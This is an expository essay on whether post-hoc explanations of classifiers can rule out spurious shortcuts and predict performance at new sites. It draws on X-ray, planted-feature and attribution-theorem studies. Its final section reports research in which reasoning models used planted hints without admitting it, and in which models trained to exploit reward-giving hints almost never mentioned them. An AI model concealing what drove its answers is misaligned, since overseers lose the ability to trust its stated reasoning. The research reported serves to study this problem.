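The two sides are closer than they first appear. In a recent version of Durán's position, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as giving users "defeasible reasons" to act on an output, which further evidence could overturn, including evidence that the model relies on a shortcut. Grote and colleagues also describe a version by Stefan Buijsman, who holds that a process needs to be reliable only in circumstances similar to the actual one, but that the range of those circumstances must be wide enough for a correct output not to be an accident. By that standard, a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow would be unreliable even for a wolf that it labels correctly, if a husky in the same snow counts as a similar case.

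## The argument from a plausible explanation to performance on new data

A hospital that has no labelled cases of its own cannot measure how well a pneumonia classifier will work there. Its staff may still look at explanations of the classifier's past predictions, see that they highlight lung tissue, and expect it to do well. Their reasoning needs five premises:

1. The explanations are faithful, so they accurately describe what the model computed on the inputs they explain.
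2. People can tell core features from spurious ones.
3. If the model had relied on a spurious feature, the explanations that people inspected would have shown it.
4. The model will use the same features on the new data.
5. Those features still determine the label there as well as they did before, and the model handles them correctly.

The argument concludes that the model will transfer to new data. Explanations of past predictions alone cannot establish premises 4 and 5, because these concern data that nobody has examined, whereas premises 1 to 3 concern data that people already have.

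### A classifier with two features

Suppose a classifier has to label X-rays as sick or healthy and has only two features to go on. The core feature is a cloudy patch in the lung, which matches the true label 90% of the time at every hospital. The spurious feature is a tag on the film. It matches the label 95% of the time in the training data but only 20% of the time at a new site, where the staff use tags differently. Suppose also that half the patients are sick and that the two features err independently. The possible combinations then occur in these proportions:

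| Patch | Tag | Share of training cases | Share of cases at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.5% | 18% |
| Right | Wrong | 4.5% | 72% |
| Wrong | Right | 9.5% | 2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5% | 8% |

A model that follows the patch scores 90% both in training and at the new site, while one that follows the tag scores 95% in training and 20% at the new site. The two features disagree in only 14% of training cases, and the tag is right in 68% of those, so combining the features would not improve on following the tag every time in training. At the new site, they disagree in 74% of cases.

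Suppose somebody inspects saliency maps from the training hospital, sees the patch highlighted, and forecasts 90% accuracy at the new site. They need premise 1, that the maps are faithful, to conclude that the patch affected the model's predictions at the training hospital. They need premise 2 to count the patch as core and the tag as spurious. They cannot learn this from the training data, where the tag is the better predictor. Outside clear cases like hospital tags, people often know too little about causes to judge whether relying on a correlation helps or harms, as Grote and colleagues point out.

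Premise 3 generalises from the inspected maps to the model as a whole. It would be false if the model relied on the tag only when the tag was unusually large, and none of the inspected X-rays had such a tag. Premise 4 extends the claim to the new site. It would be false if the model used the lung on familiar film but used another cue on images from a different scanner.

The example stipulates the 90% figure in premise 5. If another disease at the new site caused similar patches, so that the patch matched the label only 70% of the time, a model that relied on the patch would score 70%. The score also depends on how the model uses the patch. A model might count a patch as disease whenever it is brighter than some threshold, and a scanner that produces brighter images would then cause the model to classify healthy lungs as diseased. A saliency map that highlights the patch does not show this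 threshold.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the same reversal in a trained model. The label depended on a shape, and a colour agreed with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p increased from 0.5 to 0.98, training accuracy rose towards 99% while test accuracy fell to 14%. A model restricted to the shape stayed near 85% on both. Following colour alone would have given 2% on the test at p = 0.98, so the trained model must still have used shape to some extent. Real models can also mix core and spurious features, so a map that highlights the core feature does not show that the model ignores the spurious one.

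The forecast that the tag model will fail also needs outside information, because the 20% comes from knowing how the new hospital uses its tags. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), the user supplies such knowledge as a diagram of which mechanisms may differ in the new domain, and the method searches for the best classifier under those assumptions. Its experiment uses coloured images of handwritten digits, in which colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one source of training data and 80% in another. That difference already suggests that the link between colour and label is unstable, whereas data from a single hospital would not show whether the link with the tag is.

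### Finding a shortcut and finding none

Explanations are much better at exposing a shortcut than at ruling one out. If a faithful explanation shows that a classifier used the tag on one X-ray, then the classifier uses the tag at least sometimes, and developers can confirm this by covering the tag and checking whether the output changes. To conclude that a classifier uses no shortcut, developers have to rule out every possible shortcut, including ones they haven't thought of, on all inputs, not just the ones they inspected. Unlike a positive finding, this conclusion therefore depends on premise 3, that the inspected explanations would have shown a shortcut.

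A clean result is stronger evidence when the test is what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarises her idea that passing a test makes a claim more credible if the test would very probably have detected any flaw. A check that a flawed model would usually pass provides almost no support, however many models pass it.

Inspecting explanations can give strong evidence that a model relies on a shortcut, even if the inspection misses most such models, but a clean result is then almost no evidence that a model is sound. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all candidate models rely on a shortcut, and the inspection flags 10% of those models and 1% of the sound ones. A flag then raises the probability of a shortcut from 50% to 91%, while a clean result lowers it only to 48%. If the inspection flagged 95% of the models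 with shortcuts, a clean result would lower the probability to about 5%.

The chance of catching a shortcut depends partly on how many explanations people inspect. If a model relies on the shortcut for a share r of inputs, and an explanation of such an input reveals it with probability d, then the probability that n randomly chosen explanations all miss it is

$$(1 - rd)^n.$$

If a shortcut affects 2% of inputs and always shows up in their explanations, a sample of 30 explanations has a 55% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 149 explanations, or 299 if the method reveals the shortcut only half the time. Developers seldom know how many inputs a shortcut affects or how often the method reveals it. LIME and SHAP, in their standard forms, report scores without error rates, so a user cannot work out how severe the check was. A small sample can easily mislead. In the film-review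 classifier that Zhou and colleagues examined, the near-zero score of "for" suggested that filler words score between −0.05 and 0.05, but only 64% of them did.

Checks on premise 1, that the explanation is faithful, can also be too easy to pass. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Several families of explanation methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of a language model with random weights could predict to some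 extent whether a film review was positive.

A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness if the same method would have produced one for a random network. The paper recommends running each method on a randomised copy of the model and comparing the two results. It calls this a low bar, and passing it leaves most of premise 1 open, since an explanation may depend on what the model learned and still misdescribe it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related point that a check must be able to refute the explanation. One of its examples is a verbal description that says a language model is deciding to soften bad news. The description is highly plausible, but finding it plausible does not test it.

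Many explanations imply no prediction that could fail. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos's complaint that heatmaps are often descriptive aids instead of testable claims. According to the paper, an explanation that helps find faults needs a stable component to make the claim about, a predictable effect of intervening on that component, and clear criteria for success. "The classifier looks at the lungs" meets none of these conditions, whereas an experiment could refute the claim that "replacing the tag with one from a healthy patient's film will change the score by less than one percentage point". To test a whole explanation method severely, experimenters need models whose flaws they already know, which is why they plant spurious features in training data.

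### From the model to the world

Even if the explanation passes every such test, it is still a description of the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation together do not show that the model works as the phenomenon works. Post-hoc explanations are those that a separate method produces after training. Oh and Jin write the relationship as a chain,

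$$f \leftarrow h^{*} \leftarrow g^{*},$$

in which the explanation g* approximates the model h*, and the model approximates f, the process in the world that produces the outcomes. Reliability compares the model's outputs with those outcomes. Faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison uses any information about how f is organised, so improving the scores on both cannot establish a claim about its structure.

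One of the three supporting cases is a set of COVID-19 classifiers that relied on laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of an X-ray. When researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the output changed much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, so the saliency maps that highlighted the markers were faithful. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps showed markers and cloudy lung tissue in the same way, so people had to know where the images came from and what radiologists examine to recognise the markers as spurious.

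In another case, the spurious feature matches the label in every population that anybody can test. Oh and Jin suggest patient positioning as a possible example, because part of it had a consistent relationship with the label in both datasets of the COVID-19 study. A model that used signs of disease and one that used positioning would then make identical predictions on all available data, so more testing of that kind could not distinguish them. A population where positioning did not match disease would reveal the shortcut, but in this case nobody has one to test.

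A single patient who is sick but lies as healthy patients do would show whether the model relies on disease or posture. Since no such patient is available, researchers can add signs of disease to an image while keeping the posture fixed, or look for a ward where staff position every patient the same way. Both require knowledge of the disease or of hospital practice, which the explanation does not contain.

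Even a model that gives the right output on every possible input may use internal steps that differ from the process in the world, just as a table of sums gives the same answers as carrying digits for every sum it contains. Reliability and faithfulness can both be perfect whether or not the model has the right structure, so a scientist who relies only on those two properties could be right about the structure only by luck.

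Not all of these cases are a problem for transfer. A model that is right on every possible input is also right on the new data, even if its internal steps differ from how the phenomenon works. That difference matters to a biologist who wants to know how a disease works, but not to a hospital that wants correct diagnoses, and Oh and Jin accept that reliability can justify relying on predictions. The laterality markers and the posture do matter to the hospital, because a correlation that held everywhere it was checked can fail at the next site. Premise 5 therefore requires only that the relationship the model relies on continue to hold on the new data, which is a weaker claim than that the model works as the phenomenon does. Evidence for the premise must still come from outside the model and its explanation.

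Oh and Jin consider the reply that developers could build this knowledge in by allowing only models that compute their answers through the right causes. They agree that a faithful explanation would then describe real structure, down to the level of detail the developers specified, but the developers would have put that structure there by assumption. This may be enough for transfer if the developers were right about what to exclude, because a model that cannot represent the hospital tag cannot use it as a shortcut.

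### A test with causal features

If premise 5 held whenever experts approved of the features, models restricted to approved features should transfer better. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested a closely related prediction on 16 tabular classification tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. They used existing research and advice from a medical practitioner to choose the features that almost certainly cause the outcome. For diabetes, these included education, former smoking and sex. A wider set added features that arguably cause the outcome, such as obesity. They trained models on each set and on all available features, and tested them on a different domain, such as a different racial group.

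In all 16 tasks, the models with all features were more accurate than the causal models, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. If the causal models lost less accuracy out-of-distribution in any task, the difference was too small to make up for their lower accuracy in-distribution. Adding features that are effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task, also improved accuracy on new domains.

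The result does not contradict the theory that causal features are robust, which concerns the worst case. Under its assumptions, the causal parameters are

$$\theta_{\text{causal}} = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big],$$

where ℓ measures the error of the prediction f_θ(X) for the outcome Y, and 𝒬 contains every distribution that interventions on the features could produce, however large. The data must include all direct causes of the outcome, and the way those causes produce it must not change. In the X-ray example, following the patch never gives less than 90%, while following the tag could give 0% at a hospital where tags always point the wrong way. But wherever tags match the label more than 90% of the time, following the tag is better. A guarantee for the worst case is no reason to expect better results under a mild shift.

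Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked again at three of the datasets with the largest gaps. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal, including place of birth and race in the task of predicting income, were among those whose relationship to the outcome changed most between domains. Many non-causal features hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the experts' classification was wrong or that unmeasured factors affected both the features and the outcome. They also simulated an outcome as

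$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise},$$

where x is a causal feature, **r** is a list of non-causal ones, and a and **b** are fixed weights. They trained models with s = 1. When s was also 1 in the test data, the model with all features did better. When s was −1, so that the non-causal relationships reversed, the model with only x did better.

According to both papers, the theory's assumptions failed in these datasets, which is evidence against taking premise 5 for granted. Experts had good reasons for the features they chose, but the features' relationships to the label still shifted. The test does not directly refute the argument from explanations, because a core feature need not be a cause. But it does show that someone can approve of a feature without knowing that its relationship to the label will hold elsewhere.

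If a hospital has no labelled cases to check the relationship against, only background knowledge can support premise 5, for instance that pneumonia clouds the lung by the same biological process in every hospital.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Some writers think post-hoc explanations can still produce knowledge about the world. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, answers the objection that such explanations only approximate the model. Oh argues that scientists routinely learn from simplified models, and that even a directly readable model approximates the world. The defence rests on two principles. "Mediated understanding" means that knowledge comes from the interaction of the model's behaviour, the explanation method, expert knowledge and empirical tests. "Bounded factivity" means that an explanation may contain simplifications as long as its users state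 where those simplifications apply. Oh admits to having no measurable criterion for when those bounds are adequate.

The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of pancreas tissue and used attribution methods to see what the models relied on. The best model relied on two less-studied types of hormone-producing cell and on nerve structures, rather than on the insulin-producing cells that research on the disease usually emphasises. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured how far fat cells were from the clusters of hormone-producing cells, and found that the distance was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

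Oh assumed from the start that the model approximates the phenomenon well. In a later paper that does not cite the earlier one, Oh and Jin examine what follows from that assumption. They find that a good match with outcomes does not reveal how the phenomenon works, and they reject the claim that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are enough to show how something actually happens. They accept that explanations can suggest how it might happen, but a suggestion counts as a serious hypothesis only if it is connected to existing theory, to evidence from better-understood systems or to a possible experiment.

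The change is smaller in practice than in principle. Oh had already required empirical tests, so the diabetes study remains a good example of how to use explanations. Its researchers used the attribution maps to decide where to measure, and the measurements supported the claim about fat cells. But the earlier paper described explanation methods as active participants in producing knowledge, and the later one gives them a more modest role.

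## How well explanations reveal reliance on spurious features

Finding no shortcut in a model's explanations is evidence that the model doesn't use one only if the explanations would probably have revealed it. In the husky experiment they probably would have, because the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves and snow is easy to see. Researchers have since used explanations to find unintended shortcuts, and have planted less obvious ones to find out how many the explanations miss.

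### Shortcuts in existing models

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a statistical summary of small patterns in an image to a linear classifier. They were almost equally good at ranking pictures of horses above other pictures, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the deep network.

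The researchers explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the output score and passes it back through the model one layer at a time. If unit j has relevance R_j, and z_ij is the contribution of unit i in the layer below to the activity of j, then unit i receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j,$$

so the scores of the pixels add up to the output. For the deep network, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, they highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag that had gone unnoticed.

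When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. The heatmap had pointed the researchers to the tag, and these edits established that the classifier relied on it. The tag cannot account for the whole score, since most horse pictures lacked it, and the classifier also relied on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the classifier to fail on horses outside the dataset, but they tested it on edited pictures rather than a new collection.

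Few people have time to look at thousands of heatmaps, so they also developed a way to sort them. The method shrinks each heatmap to a coarse grid, links it to the heatmaps it most resembles, and uses the eigenvalues of the resulting network to estimate how many groups there are. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, it found four groups: horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles.

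The same procedure found a shortcut in the deep network, whose explanations had looked sound. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. Around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding had a large effect on the output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye. Sorting whole datasets makes such misses less likely, provided that the shortcut leaves a recurring pattern in the heatmaps and somebody recognises the pattern as spurious.

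DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained the COVID-19 classifiers that relied on laterality markers, as described in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Like the developers of published systems, they took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources correlated perfectly with the diagnosis. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, mostly cropped from scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. For comparison, they built a second dataset in which both positive and negative images came from the Valencia region of Spain.

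Networks trained on either collection did well on held-out images from it and badly on images from the other. DeGrave and colleagues checked two possible causes of this gap other than shortcuts. One was the size of the network, but simpler models did no better. The other was that the images from scientific papers might have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. The gap remained, however, when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

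Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Besides swapping the markers, the researchers moved the shoulder region to the top of the image, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose. They also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks altered the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but also added or removed markers and changed the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class.

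In this study, tests on outside data exposed the loss of accuracy, and the explanations then helped to diagnose it. The explanations also revealed a possible problem that those tests could not, because the link with patients' positioning held in both collections and may account for some of the accuracy that remained on the outside data. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease.

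### Planted features

Cases like these show that explanations can reveal shortcuts, but not how often they miss them, because nobody has a full list of what the models relied on. A common check on an explanation is to delete the parts it highlights and see how far the model's score falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how this can mislead. A model judged a piece of code to be vulnerable with a score of 100%. Deleting the 20% of words that gradients ranked highest lowered the score to 27.7%, and using integrated gradients instead lowered it to 27.6%. Deleting a random 20% lowered it further, to 11.9%. The damaged code no longer resembles the data the model learned from, so a fall in the score does not show that the deleted words mattered.

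Experimenters have a better standard for judging explanations when they plant the spurious feature themselves. They add a mark to the training images of one class, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and then check whether the explanations reveal that reliance. Adebayo and colleagues did this for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. Their marks were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the bone-age task, for example, they put the tag on images of children before puberty.

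To confirm that a model relied on a mark c that went with class j, they calculated its spurious score,

$$\text{SC}_{c,j} = \Pr\big[\,\hat y(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\,\big],$$

where ŷ(x) is the class that the model predicts for an unmarked image x. The score is the probability that adding the mark switches the prediction to class j. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the marks, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every mark and class.

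They then compared heatmaps using a standard index of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1. As a rule of thumb they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used it for three measures:

- **Known-signal detection** compares the spurious model's heatmap of a marked image with an ideal one that highlights only the mark. A high value is good.
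- **Cause for concern** compares the spurious and normal models' heatmaps of unmarked images. A high value is bad, because somebody who had only unmarked images would see little difference between the models.
- **False alarm** compares the two models' heatmaps of marked images. A high value is bad, because the normal model then seems to rely on the mark as well. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one for the spurious model.

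The table shows the results for the tag in the bone-age task. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation is a modified gradient method that produces sharper heatmaps.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
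| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the model ignored it (last row). In the dog task, the normal model's gradient heatmaps were slightly more similar to the ideal "only the tag" heatmap (0.76) than the spurious model's were (0.71), so seeing the tag highlighted in them would not have helped anyone tell whether the model used it.

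The second row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the methods do not reveal a tag the user does not know about. But by their own rule of thumb, values between 0.35 and 0.39 mean that the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar. Two models can produce different heatmaps for many reasons, so these values would need to be compared with the similarity between two normal models. A better reason to accept their conclusion in practice is that a developer normally has just one model, and a heatmap of an image without a tag cannot highlight the tag.

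All the attribution methods failed on every measure when the spurious feature was a blurred background. A heatmap shows where a model's evidence lies but not which property of that region matters, so even a perfect one could only have highlighted the background. Such shortcuts also occur in real datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each test a dataset for one particular shortcut. These models detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

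Methods that do not use heatmaps also required the experimenters to suspect the spurious feature beforehand. When they tested for the marks themselves, concept scores (TCAV) revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the scores of the spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. However, concept scores raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps. For all three marks, rankings of influential training examples contained more marked images when the model was spurious, but only when the test image also carried the mark.

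### Whether people notice

A similarity index is a poor substitute for human judgement, so Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants judged dog-breed classifiers from the predictions alone or with SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores or influential training examples. The experimenters told only one of two randomly assigned groups about the possible spurious signals. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

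| | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Unlike the husky experiment, this one included a sound model, so it can separate better judgement from general suspicion. Influential examples produced only suspicion, with the same median rating for both models. Heatmaps and concept scores lowered the ratings of the spurious model among people who had been told nothing, but only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. People rejected the spurious model only when they had both concept scores and a warning about what to look for. Since the concept score identifies and quantifies the spurious feature, these participants had little left to discover.

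### Why other tests reach different conclusions

Two years earlier, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained a network on pictures in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The network could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy. They explained its predictions with 15 attribution methods and compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

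The researchers also used a second ideal, weighted by the heatmap that the same method produced for the background alone. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this ideal, and one of the two weak methods rose from 0.08 to 0.98. This standard is lenient because it is partly made from the method's own output. The experiment also had no counterpart to the false-alarm measure, so it did not show whether a sound model's heatmaps would have highlighted the same backgrounds.

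The 54 participants in that study were unsure what to conclude about the spurious model. Their median rating was 2 for the spurious model and 4 for a normal model when they saw heatmaps from gradients or SmoothGrad, but 3 for both models with integrated gradients. Most participants said that the spurious model's heatmaps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended it. They were much more certain about a model trained on wrong labels, but they had mostly noticed its wrong predictions rather than anything in the heatmaps. If a model's shortcut works on the images people are shown, they have no wrong predictions to notice.

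*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) defends some explanation methods. The researchers used models that detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. They then measured the share of the added pixels that fell within the top tenth of pixels in the heatmap, and checked whether the heatmap changed when they added or removed the mark. SHAP did best among the methods that explain an existing model. It found the tag extremely well but had trouble with the lines, probably because it scores whole patches of the image, which cover a small tag better than a long thin line. Attri-Net, a classifier that first produces a heatmap for each disease and then bases its prediction on those heatmaps, had the best balance.

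The studies disagree partly because they tested different methods. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested only gradient-based attributions, which Sun and colleagues also found to perform poorly. The two studies agree about guided backpropagation. It scored highest for known-signal detection in the bone-age task, but in the chest X-rays it highlighted the mark just as much when no training image had contained it. It seems to respond to conspicuous marks whether or not the model uses them.

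The studies also addressed different questions. Sun and colleagues measured detection only on images where the mark changed the prediction, and their measure requires knowing where the mark is. Their result is therefore about how well a heatmap displays a shortcut that is present in the image and changes the prediction. A developer who doesn't suspect a shortcut may never look at such an image, and may not understand the highlighted region if they do. Sun and colleagues did not test this with people, and name such a test as the next step.

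Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the person with a trained classifier. For each planted feature (a square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 200 models to recognise simple shapes, 100 that relied on the feature and 100 that did not. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the model relied on the planted feature. They then tested the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would be right half the time.

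On three-dimensional shapes, the detector was right for 100% of integrated-gradients heatmaps with the square, 99.6% with the stripe and 98.7% with the noise. It did almost as well on heatmaps of images that had no planted feature and came from a class unrelated to it, where a person would see no obvious sign of a shortcut. On flat shapes, its accuracy with heatmaps was lower, at 72% to 83%, and it did better with influential training examples, at 80% to 89%. Concept-based explanations were the weakest overall.

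Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the three measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. They created some heatmaps that revealed a planted stripe perfectly and others of random noise. The perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 for known-signal detection and the random ones 0.965, so the measure barely distinguished between them. The detector's accuracy was 82% with the perfect heatmaps and 51% with the random ones.

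This shows that heatmaps can contain information about shortcuts that people do not see. But the experimenters had trained the detector on thousands of explanations labelled by source, from models with the feature it was meant to detect. Researchers have no such training set for a shortcut they do not suspect. The result would be more relevant to unknown shortcuts if a detector trained on squares and stripes could also recognise models that rely on, say, blur. The current result is compatible with the finding that people need to know which shortcut they are looking for.

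He and colleagues suggest a test that would catch methods that highlight everything conspicuous. They plant a trigger, a small pattern that makes the model give a chosen answer, and save copies of the model as it learns to respond to the pattern. A faithful method should highlight a larger share of the trigger as the model's response grows. A method that highlighted the trigger equally at every stage would show no such relationship, however good its final heatmap looked. In their example, the correlation between the share highlighted and the model's response was 0.98 for gradients and 0.61 for LIME.

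### A theorem about complete and linear attributions

The experiments don't show whether better software would solve the problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that it would not for one large family of methods, those that are both complete and linear, at least without further assumptions about the model. Many people regard these properties as advantages, and integrated gradients and SHAP have both. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output, if the baseline is a distribution of inputs). It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

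An attribution that satisfies completeness can fail to show how much a small change in a spurious feature would change a model's output. Suppose a model's pneumonia score f(u) depends only on the brightness u of a hospital tag, the image being explained has u = 1, and the baseline is u = 0. Completeness then fixes the tag's attribution at f(1) − f(0). This is 0 for a model that always outputs 0. It is also 0 for a model whose output starts at 0, falls to −1 at u = 0.9, then climbs steeply through 0 at u = 1 to reach 1 at u = 1.1, although a slightly brighter tag would change that model's output a great deal. A third model, which outputs 0 at the baseline and 5 for every brightness between 0.9 and 1.1, gives the tag an attribution of 5, although small changes to the tag don't affect its output.

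The theorem generalises this. Choose a feature j, an interval around its value in x, and any two ways in which the output might behave on that interval, for example staying constant or changing by at least ε. A user sees the attributions and applies some rule to decide which of the two describes the model. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a model that responds to the feature, and its specificity is the probability that it clears one that does not, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. For every complete and linear method and every rule,

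$$\text{specificity} \;\le\; 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Somebody who ignored the attributions and flagged models by tossing a coin would do equally well, with 0.5 for both.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside the interval. This is usually true when the baseline is a black image or the training data. The proof also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in either chosen way inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this assumption, but linear models do not, and their attributions do reveal how the output depends on each feature.

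So a watermark's score, whether zero or high, does not establish whether the model responds to changes in the watermark. But the theorem concerns guarantees for every possible model, and training may rarely produce models whose scores mislead in this way. It also concerns changes near the feature's actual value. In the tag example, the attribution correctly gives the effect of replacing the tag with the baseline. When several features interact, a single score may not give even that effect.

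Bilodeau and colleagues therefore examined how often the problem arises, first in simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 does not match the true direction of the effect in a quarter to a half of these models. They then trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets. To find out which features mattered, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded how much the output changed.

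SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all of these experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, which fits the paper's other result that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. On images, every method performed close to chance, but the features there were single pixels. A network can ignore any one pixel of a tag while relying on the whole tag, so the image results are only weak evidence about whether these methods reveal reliance on tags.

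*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions. Even when there is only one group of correlated features, scores for individual features cannot represent some of these functions, but scores for whole groups can. This suggests that treating a tag as one feature is better than scoring its pixels separately, although someone then has to decide which pixels to group.

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose that the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature. To find out whether it reaches at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, where a model that ignores the feature would output 0, one can try n random values. This never flags a model that ignores the feature, and it catches one that responds with probability

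$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a 92% chance. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten pixels of a watermark need about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. That is feasible for one suspected watermark, but not for searching every combination of pixels in an image. The test is reliable because the user has already said which feature to change, so it has the same limit as the concept scores in the study of 200 people.

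### Hints in prompts

Experimenters can run a similar experiment on language models that explain their answers in words. They plant a feature by adding a hint about the answer to the prompt. If the model gives the hinted answer with the hint and a different one without it, the hint affected the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions, such as a remark about what a professor believes or an answer hidden in the accompanying data. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most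 of the settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. If a model's reasoning didn't mention a hint, that was therefore little evidence that the model hadn't used one.

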